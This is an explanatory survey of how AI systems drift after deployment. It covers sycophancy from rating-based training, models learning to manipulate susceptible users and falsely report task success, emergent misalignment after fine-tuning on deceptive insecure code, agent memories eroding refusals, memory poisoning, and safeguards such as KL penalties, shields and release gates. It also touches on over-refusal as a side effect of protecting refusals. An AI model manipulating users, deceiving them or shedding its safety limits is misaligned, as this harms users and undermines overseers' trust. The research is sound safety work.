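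Replacing human raters with a language model does not remove the problem. The same researchers had Claude Opus write scoring instructions for 20 desirable qualities, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained some copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with these instructions and others with instructions that favoured the opposite qualities. After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases and the second in 36.9%, and the first group's rate was higher for all 20 qualities. But the researchers had chosen those 20 from 3,602 because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. When they used 20 randomly chosen qualities instead, the first group's rate was higher for some and lower for others.

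### A reward for nerdiness and the spread of goblins

A reward intended for one group of users can change the replies everyone gets. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's replies, and "gremlin" 52% more often. Use of such words rose again with GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the cause to "Nerdy", a personality users could select.

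ChatGPT's playful "Nerdy" style produced 2.5% of its replies but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per reply as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI had used a reward during training to encourage this style. When its researchers compared replies to the same task, those with "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to score higher on this reward in 76.2% of the data sets they examined.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were in the prompt. But as these words became more common in Nerdy replies, they increased by nearly the same proportion in replies without the instructions. The same weights produce both kinds of reply, so training that changes one can also change the other. OpenAI also found many examples containing the words in the data it used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. OpenAI suspects a feedback loop, where the model's own replies became training examples and strengthened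 the pattern.

OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it used the words even more than GPT-5.4, though it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction against them to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite the case as an example of how changing one tendency can affect another. Words like "goblin" are harmless and easy to count, but the same process could spread a habit that can't be found by searching for particular words.

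### Manipulation aimed at a few users

OpenAI could see the problem with GPT-4o because the model flattered people in general. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model could learn to behave badly only with users who reward it for doing so.

They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. In each round, the researchers collected conversations, labelled the best-rated and worst-rated ones as good and bad examples, and trained the model on them. They created about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds:

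- users who want support for a harmful habit, such as drug use
- users who want to book a ticket with a tool that returns an error they can't see
- users who are unsure whether to try something harmful
- users who ask about politics and reveal their own views

When every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use, left out the risks of harmful actions and agreed with extreme political opinions. In the booking conversations, it falsely claimed that the booking had succeeded or suggested that the trip might be a bad idea.

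The researchers then made only some of the users in the first group susceptible. The rest gave good ratings to sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage their harmful habits, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

A model trained on user ratings can score higher by giving harmful encouragement only to users who are susceptible to it. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and rate harmful encouragement +1 and sound advice 0, while everyone else rates encouragement −1 and sound advice +1. Giving everyone sound advice earns an average of 0.98, and giving everyone encouragement earns −0.96. Encouraging only the susceptible users and giving the rest sound advice earns 1.00. The gain of 0.02 is too small for a company to notice in its average ratings, but training still pushes the model toward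 targeting susceptible users.

Standard tests did not reveal the change. With 2% of users susceptible, the model scored no differently from the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing safety examples into the training data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, this stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

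The study did not involve real users, and Williams and colleagues describe some of its settings as unrealistic. They also told the model that wrote the susceptible users' backgrounds to imply that these people were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, although they report that the result did not require this cue. The experiment shows that training can produce targeted manipulation if some users reward it, but not how many real users would. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also developed harmful behaviour under this kind of training.

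Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. But users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, and a memory feature makes more of this information available, so a model can learn tricks that work on particular users. The researchers expect that separate weights for each user would make this problem worse.

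### Do memory and profiles increase agreement?

In its 2025 account, OpenAI said memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. To measure the effect directly, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) later asked 38 US students to use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks (*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*). Each student made 90 requests on average.

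The researchers then asked five models for advice on 10 personal conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The models answered without context, with a student's chat history, or with a memory profile drawn from that history. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

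| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

For three of the models, the profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. Jain and colleagues think the instruction to personalise that came with the profile may be partly responsible. Long conversations unrelated to the student also raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro, so part of the effect may come from the extra text alone. The researchers could not test the companies' memory features directly, so they built a simple one of their own.

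Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated these explanations better. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages from invented users, each designed to invite unjustified agreement. Placing the user's profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points on average. Another person's profile made little difference, and a long conversation about maths, science and coding lowered the rate by 1.5 points, so the increase came mainly from the match between the profile and the user. Across the 14 models, the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

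Memory software can also make sycophancy worse by keeping the wrong part of a conversation. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated users who expressed a misconception to an assistant. They later asked a model a related question and counted how often it gave up an answer it would otherwise have got right for one that fit the misconception. On moral questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 5.7% when it had the full conversation. When it had notes from a commercial memory system instead, the rate was 18.1% with Zep, 34.3% with MemOS and 41.2% with Mem0. On science questions, the rate rose only from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%.

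The researchers attribute much of the increase to how these systems condense a conversation. The notes can keep the user's mistaken claim but leave out the assistant's correction. In a further test on moral questions, Mem0's sycophancy rate was 43.7% when the assistant had supported the user's view and 42.1% when it had criticised that view. The rate fell to 6.9% when the user accepted the criticism. People who are corrected and don't reply could therefore see their old mistake repeated in later answers.

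Even a casual remark can affect a factual answer. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) preceded factual questions with remembered remarks that pointed to a wrong answer. For example, a note that the user learned at school that the Great Wall is visible from space might come before a question about whether it is. With these remarks, the accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 56.1% to 40.2%.

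The highest figure, a median failure rate of 97%, comes from *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 200 combinations of memories and questions designed to reveal sycophancy. The researchers had searched for combinations that made models fail and kept those that also worked on other models, so the result shows that nearly every model had the weakness but does not estimate how often memory causes sycophancy in everyday use. The other studies also used artificial tests, but their comparisons with and without memory give good evidence that memory often increases agreement, by an amount that depends heavily on the model and the memory software.

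### Could a system change what people want?

The experiments so far treat users' preferences as fixed, but a system could also raise its score by changing them. Suppose a feed shows 100 videos a week to someone with varied tastes, who clicks on 30 of them when the selection is varied. If the feed showed only angry political clips, the person would click on 20 in the first week, then acquire a taste for them and click on 60 in every later week. A system that maximises each week's clicks separately will keep the variety, because 30 is more than 20. Over ten weeks, however, variety earns 300 clicks and the angry clips earn 20 + 9 × 60 = 560, so a system that learns to maximise the ten-week total has an incentive to change the person's tastes.

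David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike examined this incentive in 2020, using the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for changes that a system causes in its own inputs. Their simulations showed that the incentive can affect even a system designed to consider only immediate rewards, if an outer process compares several versions of the system over a longer period and copies the most successful. A company that runs an A/B test for ten weeks and keeps the feed with the most clicks would make the same kind of selection. They also tested a remedy, rotating learning systems among groups of users so that no system benefits from the changes it has caused.

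In 2022 Micah Carroll and colleagues proposed that designers predict, before releasing a recommender, how it would shift people's preferences. Designers could then penalise unwanted shifts, for example those that depart from how people's tastes would have developed without the system. In simulations, recommenders trained with this penalty avoided manipulative behaviour and still attracted engagement. Deciding which shifts are acceptable is hard, because people often value tastes that a recommendation helped them discover.

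Field experiments have tested whether feeds change people, mostly their political attitudes. Around the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to compare algorithmic ranking with a chronological feed, in samples of more than 20,000 users each on Facebook and Instagram. Users with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms, but after three months the two groups did not differ significantly in polarisation or political knowledge. In a related experiment, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reduced what Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on their attitudes. Critics later noted that Facebook had temporarily changed its ranking around the election to limit misinformation, so the comparison with the chronological feed may not reflect the usual algorithm.

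A 2023 experiment on X had a different result. Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed moved toward more conservative positions on some issues, but switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm led people to follow new accounts, which they kept following after it was turned off. If so, turning a feed off for three months could produce no change even though the feed had influenced people earlier.

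The null results count against claims that ranking quickly transforms political beliefs, but none of the three experiments tested whether a system had learned to shift people's tastes because doing so made people easier to satisfy. In exploratory runs, Williams and colleagues trained models to maximise ratings over conversations of up to 10 steps, and saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with training over one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation over long periods more effective.

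### When personal context makes answers safer

A chatbot that knows nothing about a user can also give dangerous advice. A fasting plan may be reasonable for most adults but harmful to someone recovering from an eating disorder. In 2025 Yuchen Wu and colleagues tested six language models on high-risk personal questions, on topics such as health and relationships, with and without background information about the user. The background information raised the average safety score by 43.2%. The score covered empathy and how well the reply suited the user as well as attention to risk, so it partly rewarded personalisation.

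The commercial memory systems can also help when users' information is right. Bensal and colleagues looked at questions that models had answered incorrectly without context. When the simulated user had earlier expressed the correct view, memory led the models to the right answer on 72–87% of the moral questions and 38–43% of the science questions. On science, the full conversation helped about as often as memory did. The models followed the user's view whether it was right or wrong.

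A system should therefore treat a user's circumstances differently from the user's opinions. If a user takes a blood thinner, that should affect an answer about painkillers, but the user's belief that the two are safe together should not. Xiang and colleagues make a similar distinction in their benchmark, where a user's preferences should guide a recommendation but not settle a question of fact. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that memory software could withhold a user's profile, or summarise it differently, when a task calls for correction.

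Software that ignored all memories would avoid this kind of sycophancy but lose the safety benefits. To detect models that ignore memories, Pulipaka and colleagues included 100 questions that a model could answer well only by using what it knew about the person. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate of sycophancy among the 18 models, but Claude Opus 4.5 did best on the questions where memory helped. Across the models, avoiding sycophancy was only weakly related to using memory well.

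## Do safety limits survive when a system adapts?

Companies train chatbots to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions on making a weapon, and to follow other safe habits, such as keeping passwords out of their replies. Developers usually teach a model to refuse by fine-tuning it on harmful requests paired with suitable refusals, rather than by writing a rule in code. The habit is stored in the same weights that the model uses to do arithmetic or write a letter, so later training that changes those weights can also change the habit. A separate filter outside the model doesn't have this weakness unless it adapts too.

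### How new training erases old skills

A neural network trained on one task and then another often loses much of its ability at the first, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This happens because gradient descent lowers the loss on the current examples, and that loss does not measure performance on the earlier task.

Suppose the publisher's reading-time program now uses the formula

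minutes = u × pages + v × footnotes

The program first learns from single pages of novels, which have no footnotes and take three minutes each to read. The weight u settles at 3, and v stays at its starting value of 0. The publisher then trains the program only on one-page legal documents, which have one footnote and take seven minutes each. Gradient descent raises both weights by the same amount until they add up to 7, at u = 5 and v = 2. The program is now right about legal documents, but its prediction for a page of a novel has risen from three minutes to five.

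The weights u = 3 and v = 4 would have fitted both kinds of document. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, argue that a large network probably has such a solution close to its old weights, because many different settings of the weights perform equally well. Their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), steers training toward it by adding a penalty to the loss:

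L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

- L_B(θ) is the ordinary loss on the new task, B.
- θᵢ is the current value of weight number i, and θ*ᵢ is its value at the end of the old task. The squared difference grows as the weight moves away.
- Fᵢ is the weight's importance to the old task. It is high if a small change in the weight would sharply raise the old loss.
- λ sets how much the old task counts compared with the new one.
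- Σᵢ means that the penalties for all the weights are added together.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back toward its old value, with stiffer springs for more important weights. In the publisher's program, F is 2 for the page weight u and 0 for the footnote weight v, since footnotes never mattered for novels. If λ is also 2, moving u from 3 to 5 adds 2 × 2² = 8 to the loss, while moving v adds nothing. The total loss is lowest at u = 3 and v = 4, which gives the right predictions for both kinds of document. If both weights had an F of 2, training would settle at u = 4 and v = 1, and the program would wrongly predict four minutes for the novel and five for the legal document.

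Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern with handwritten digits, where each new task scrambled the pixels in a different way. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks, and an equal penalty on changing any weight left too little room to learn new tasks. EWC let the network learn a long series of tasks with only a modest rise in errors. The researchers also trained a network on ten Atari games in turn, scored so that human-level play in all ten would total 10. The total never rose above 1 with ordinary training, while the network learned several games with EWC. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiments in a paper of the same title and confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting but makes learning new tasks slightly less efficient.

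EWC protects only the behaviour that developers use to calculate F. If they calculate F from arithmetic problems, a weight that is important for refusals may get a low F value and so change freely.

### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave the first clear evidence that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two safety-trained models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and then tested them on 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. Fine-tuning on small sets of deliberately harmful examples removed most of the effect of the safety training. Ordinary data sets such as Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers, also weakened it, but less. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have lost what they learned in safety training,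 or that training to always be helpful may conflict with learned refusals.

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treat the problem as catastrophic forgetting and compare remedies for it. They first trained LLaMA2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 10,000 safety examples. Half were harmful requests with refusals, and half were harmless requests that sounded harmful. They then fine-tuned the model on school maths problems, film reviews or programming tasks, none of which contained anything harmful.

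Besides EWC, they tested two methods that keep some of the safety examples for later training. If an update would make the model worse on the stored examples, A-GEM removes the part that conflicts with them. Dark experience replay (DER) also stores the scores that the safe model gave to possible next tokens, and penalises the new model for departing from them. The table shows how often the model gave an unsafe reply to a harmful request, with its score on the new task in brackets.

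| Training method | Maths | Film reviews | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% (24.8) | 6.2% (95.4) | 46.4% (20.7) |
| EWC | 44.8% (23.8) | 1.6% (92.2) | 8.7% (8.5) |
| A-GEM | 0.9% (22.6) | 1.6% (95.4) | 0.4% (20.7) |
| DER | 0.5% (22.0) | 0.7% (94.4) | 0.5% (18.9) |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the maths model gave unsafe replies more than ten times as often as the film-review model, so the effect of harmless data depends heavily on the task. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) left the maths model unsafe and cut the programming score by more than half. Storing examples worked much better, though they amounted to 5% of the new training data.

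DER also made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests, which these scores do not measure. In a further test, where a tenth of the new maths data was harmful, DER kept unsafe replies to 2.3%, compared with 76.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. But the model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning.

The comparison between methods is fair because every version started from the same model. The 66% figure is a poor guide to current commercial models, which receive far more safety training than 10,000 examples.

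### A narrow lesson that spreads

Fine-tuning can also make a model behave harmfully in areas far removed from its training examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The resulting model produced malicious advice and statements that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

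When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the effect disappeared. Flawed code was therefore not enough to cause it, and the intention to deceive in the original examples had apparently influenced the model too. The model trained on those original examples still refused harmful requests more often than a model fine-tuned to accept them, so a test of refusals alone would have underestimated how much it had changed.

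Pacchiardi and colleagues group this result with the spread of goblins in ChatGPT. An adaptive coding tool could also receive insecure examples, because programmers sometimes keep flawed code that appears to work. But those examples would be mixed with a lot of sound code, whereas Betley's model was fine-tuned only on flawed code. The experiment doesn't show what share of the examples would have to be flawed to produce the effect in everyday use.

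### Long conversations

A model's safe behavior can weaken even if its weights stay fixed, because its replies also depend on the text in the context window. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards are less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that violates its safeguards.

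Pacchiardi and colleagues also list the erosion of safety limits among the failures that current models show within a conversation. The studies they cite for this are about jailbreaks, in which users deliberately try to get past the limits, so the studies are weaker evidence about ordinary long chats.

### Agents that learn from their own work

An agent is a language model that can carry out a task in several steps, for example by browsing websites, running code or sending email. Some agents save notes about what worked and retrieve them for similar tasks. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent summarise its strategies over three rounds of ordinary software repairs. Before this, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its context window, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests it carried out harmfully rose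 from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references raised refusals to 66.9%.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, studied why harmless memories have this effect. They let agents build up memories from harmless web tasks and then gave them harmful tasks. To check whether the extra text alone was responsible, they also replaced the memories with an equal amount of extra text in the system prompt. The table shows the share of harmful web tasks the agents carried out.

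| Model | Before | With memories | Longer prompt, no memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The longer prompt made little difference, so the content of the memories caused most of the increase in unsafe behavior. Zhao and colleagues read the cases that had turned from safe to unsafe and found that the memories mostly described how to complete tasks and gave no guidance on when to stop. Retrieving more memories at once made the agents less safe.

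Some of the apparent loss of safety came from the agent becoming more competent. In tests with household tasks, 18% to 39% of the changed cases, depending on the model, happened mainly because the memories helped the agent format its output correctly. Formatting errors had previously kept it from completing the harmful task.

Memories of refusing harmful tasks limited the damage, but the agents then did worse on harmless tasks. As with DER, protecting refusals made the system more likely to refuse too much.

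Changes in memory can also have sudden effects. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every ten rounds. It behaved steadily until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to associate refunds with good ratings. Models that trained their weights on coding problems they had made up became less safe more gradually, over 200 steps. The refund case is a single simulation with ten test questions, so it shows that a collapse can happen but not how often.

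### What builds up in ordinary office work

It is hard to tell whether an agent in everyday use is becoming less safe or handling more sensitive work. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran email agents on an Enron employee's mailbox from the period before the energy company collapsed. Violations, such as leaks of private information, accumulated over time in agents with and without memory, partly because the emails became more sensitive.

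To separate the two causes, the researchers saved the agent's memory at intervals and gave each saved version the same requests. They counted a violation only if the agent behaved unsafely with its memory, behaved safely without it and used unsafe content from the memory. In simulated work at a medical practice and a university registry, the violation rate rose to between 30% and 50% for memory designs that searched widely through old material, but stayed between about 10% and 20% for a design that kept mainly recent exchanges. The rate still generally rose when the researchers shuffled the order of past interactions, so the increase came mainly from what the agents had stored.

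Some violations came from combining facts that were harmless on their own. In one case, an agent processed emails about two employees' severance payments, £15,000 and £25,000, and summarised them as a range. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, a figure nobody had authorised.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested agents that have access to a developer's files and passwords. They added up to 20,000 tokens of notes about routine, unrelated work, and passwords leaked more often in all seven combinations of model and software they tried. Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest increase. GPT-5.4 leaked passwords in two of the 20 tasks with one agent platform and six with another. Because the notes both added text and made access to passwords seem routine, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

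For the office agents, the researchers deliberately included requests that had caused at least one memory design to fail in a pilot, so these rates do not estimate how often violations happen in real offices. They found the same upward trend with randomly chosen requests, but at lower rates.

An agent can also apply a user's personal preferences where they don't belong. For example, it might choose too short a backup period for a company's records because the user is thrifty in private purchases. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, tested eight models on 105 scenarios written to provoke this kind of error. The models chose worse settings for their tools in 38–83% of cases with such preferences in memory, and in 5–12% with neutral memories.

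Agents that write their own tools can repeat a mistake when they reuse a tool. Shao and colleagues describe an agent that made a tool for removing names and phone numbers from customer data and later used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which can help identify a patient. In 25 pairs of tasks designed to expose security flaws, agents created an unsafe tool or used a sound one unsafely in 65.5% of cases, averaged over eight models.

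### Deliberate corruption

People can also corrupt an adaptive system on purpose by influencing what it learns from. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from Twitter users, and withdrew it within a day because users had got it to post racist and abusive messages. In 2008 Blaine Nelson and colleagues showed that someone who controlled 1% of the messages a spam filter learned from could make the filter useless. Microsoft reported in 2026 that companies were trying to get assistants to remember them as trustworthy, so that the assistants would favour them in later recommendations.

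In a chatbot without memory, the effect of a misleading message ends with the conversation. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes how a false instruction in an agent's memory can keep returning during harmless tasks. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) says memory can become "silently authoritative" when a system reuses a passing exchange as if it were established knowledge. The paper adds that existing findings do not show how common such failures are in deployed products.

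An ordinary change in a user's preferences can leave the same record as tampering. If a spam filter's log shows that someone moved ten newsletters from one sender to the inbox, the owner may have wanted them, or an intruder may have wanted that sender's future messages to get through. *CAPTURE* (2026) treats distinguishing real preference changes from memory poisoning as a separate research problem.

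Protecting a system against corruption does not necessarily prevent drift. Screening training data for harmful material could catch many malicious examples, but a company would have no reason to reject the school maths problems that weakened refusals in the experiment by Alssum and colleagues.

### From one-off experiments to everyday learning

Most of the evidence on whether safety limits survive changes to a model's weights comes from experiments in which researchers chose a data set, fine-tuned a model once and tested the result. Pacchiardi and colleagues use such experiments only as an analogue for continual learning, which they expect to create more opportunities for the same failures. This is plausible because refusals are encoded in the weights in both cases, and gradient descent does not preserve behaviour that the loss does not measure.

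The effect could be much larger or smaller in everyday use. A model that learns from real users is trained on a mixture of tasks, including some requests it should refuse, so training may regularly reinforce its refusals. The company can also add stored safety examples to every update. But users seldom give a thumbs-up to a refusal, so learning from their ratings could weaken refusals through the same pressure that encourages sycophancy.

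Researchers have studied slow learning from ordinary users much less than one-off fine-tuning. The longer experiments come closer to this kind of learning, but Shao and colleagues' models trained on problems the models had generated themselves, and Zhao and colleagues' agents worked on benchmark tasks for at most 800 steps. Cursor trains Composer on real use, but its published A/B results cover only edits, complaints and waiting time, not refusals.

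A slow decline may also escape tests that would easily detect the damage from one round of fine-tuning. Suppose each update lowers a model's refusal rate by 0.1 percentage points. On the 330 harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues used, that is a third of one refusal, too small a change to distinguish from chance. After 100 updates, which would take about three weeks at Cursor's pace of one every five hours, the model would refuse 33 fewer instructions. Developers who compared each version only with the one before it could have approved all 100 updates.

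## How can learning after deployment be kept within limits?

Designers can keep a system from slowly getting worse as it learns by deciding before release what it may change and by how much, who approves changes and how to undo them. Every limit also blocks some changes that would have helped users.

### What may change

The small firm could let users' corrections change its spam filter's word counts but not its whitelist. Mail from addresses on the whitelist would then always arrive, whatever the filter learned about words.

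Learning is bounded if the designer can say in advance how much all updates together can change the system's behaviour. If a heating controller is allowed to shift its 19-degree limit by at most two degrees as it learns, a tester can check both extremes, 17 and 21 degrees. Nobody can test the extremes of a neural network whose billions of weights can all change.

Updates also differ in whether people can read them and whom they affect. A user who finds the note "prefers short answers" can guess what it does and delete it, but can't tell what an adapter does by reading its 64,000 numbers. A bad note or adapter affects one user, and deleting it changes nothing for anyone else, whereas a bad update to shared weights affects every user.

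Readable updates can still have large effects. The strategy notes that weakened the refusals of Shao and colleagues' coding agent were ordinary text.

In his post for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez suggests dividing a model into stable components, which hold its safe behaviour, and plastic ones, which learn, though he says such ideas are not fully developed. Freezing the main model and training only an adapter resembles this division but does not protect the safe behaviour, because the adapter's weights enter the same calculations as the frozen ones and can change a refusal as easily as a writing style.

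### How far an update may go

A company that trains a chatbot on users' ratings can subtract a penalty for moving away from the model it tested and approved. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(new, approved)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's replies differ from the approved model's:

KL(new, approved) = Σ p_new(y) × ln(p_new(y) / p_approved(y))

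Here p_new(y) and p_approved(y) are the probabilities the two models assign to reply y, and Σ sums over all possible replies. If the models behave identically, the divergence is 0. The number β sets how heavily each unit of divergence is penalised. This penalty applies to changes in the model's output, whereas elastic weight consolidation penalises changes in its weights.

Suppose the approved model gives an honest reply to a certain prompt 90% of the time and a flattering one 10% of the time. Users rate the honest reply 0.5 on average and the flattering one 0.9. Without a penalty, the model scores highest if it always flatters. With a penalty, the best new probabilities are the old ones, each multiplied by e^(reward/β), then rescaled to add up to 1.

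| β | Flattering replies after training |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 100% |
| 0.1 | 86% |
| 0.4 | 23% |
| 1 | 14% |

The penalty limits useful changes as much as harmful ones. If the rarer reply were a correct answer that the approved model seldom gave, a β of 0.4 would also hold it to 23%.

The choice of which model to measure from also matters. If the company measures each update from the latest version instead of the approved one, a β of 0.4 lets flattery rise from 10% to 23%, then 45%, 69% and 86%. If it always measures from the approved model, flattery stays at 23% however many rounds of training follow. Barez's post proposes a similar rule, which he calls a drift bound, that would require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested. Straying too far would automatically trigger new tests.

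The average divergence can be small even when behavior changes greatly for a few people. Raising flattery from 10% to 23% for everyone gives an average divergence of about 0.07. Raising harmful replies from 1% to 99% for only 2% of users gives about 0.09, which is only slightly more. A company that monitored only the average could therefore miss the kind of targeted manipulation that Williams and colleagues produced.

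Limiting the size of an update does not guarantee that it is an improvement either. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (2019) reviews reinforcement learning methods that guarantee better performance at every step. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a popular method that grew out of this work, limits how far each update can move a program's policy, meaning its way of choosing actions. The paper concludes that TRPO is very efficient but "cannot be considered safe". The theory behind TRPO guarantees improvement only for very small steps, and the practical version takes larger ones to learn at a useful speed.

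### Fixed rules around a learned part

Engineers can also let the learned part change freely and add a shield, a fixed program that checks each action the learned part proposes and replaces any that could lead to an unsafe state. Suppose a learned controller heats a greenhouse that must not go above 30 degrees, and the air can warm by up to one more degree after the heater goes off. The shield then has to turn the heater off at 29 degrees. The limit holds whatever the controller learns, provided that the thermometer works and the one-degree estimate is right.

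In 2018 Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues showed how to compute such a shield automatically from a formal safety requirement and a model of how the surroundings respond. Runtime assurance applies the same idea to whole controllers. A monitor checks an advanced controller and, if the system gets close to a limit, switches control to a simpler, thoroughly tested one.

Allowing for uncertainty reduces performance near the limit. If the greenhouse's designers are unsure how much the air keeps warming after the heat goes off and allow for three degrees, the shield cuts the heat at 27 degrees, even on days when 29 would have been safe and better for the plants.

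Pacchiardi and colleagues note that shielding requires a formal description of the task, and that such descriptions do not transfer easily to general-purpose models. A shield for the greenhouse needs one number and a forecast of how it will change, while a shield for a chatbot would need a definition of harmful advice and a forecast of what each user will do with a reply.

Fixed rules work for an assistant's actions that have a definite form, such as payments. An assistant can learn how its owner likes to handle invoices while ordinary code blocks any payment above £100 that the owner has not confirmed. This rule still allows many small payments, so the designer may want a daily limit as well.

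### Who approves an update

A person can review a new checkpoint every few weeks, and users can approve notes about themselves, but neither method works for weights that change many times a day for millions of people. A company that wants frequent updates therefore needs an automatic release gate, which accepts an update only if the evidence for it meets a standard set in advance. Cursor's tests before each release of Composer have a similar purpose.

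*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes an algorithm that limits the risk of adopting a policy that performs too poorly. The user chooses a minimum level of performance and a probability δ, such as 5%. The algorithm searches for a better policy but returns one only if the chance of approving a policy below the minimum is at most δ. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution, and the old policy stays in use.

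A simple version of such a gate uses Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to any independent outcomes scored between 0 and 1. After n trials, a lower limit on the true average is

measured average − √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

For δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3. Suppose the current program has a known average score of 0.80 and an update averages 0.83 in trials. After 1,000 trials, the lower limit is 0.83 − 0.039 = 0.791. That is below 0.80, so the company keeps the current program and continues testing. If the average is still 0.83 after 5,000 trials, the lower limit is 0.83 − 0.017 = 0.813, and the update passes.

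The update would first have passed after about 1,700 trials. With a gain of 0.01 instead of 0.03, it would need about 15,000, so the gate delays small improvements the most. If the update really is better by 0.03 and the old program handles 5,000 requests while the update is being tested, users lose the equivalent of 150 perfect outcomes.

Hoeffding's inequality is cautious because it allows for the widest possible spread of scores. If each outcome is either a success or a failure, an approximate method based on the observed spread gives a lower limit of about 0.81 after only 1,000 trials, and the update passes at once. Thomas and colleagues compared an exact method of their own with two approximate ones. In a simulation where a car has to rock its way out of a valley, with only 50 recorded attempts, the exact method never approved a change, while one of the approximate methods found improvements.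 All the methods wrongly approved a policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases, far below the permitted 5%.

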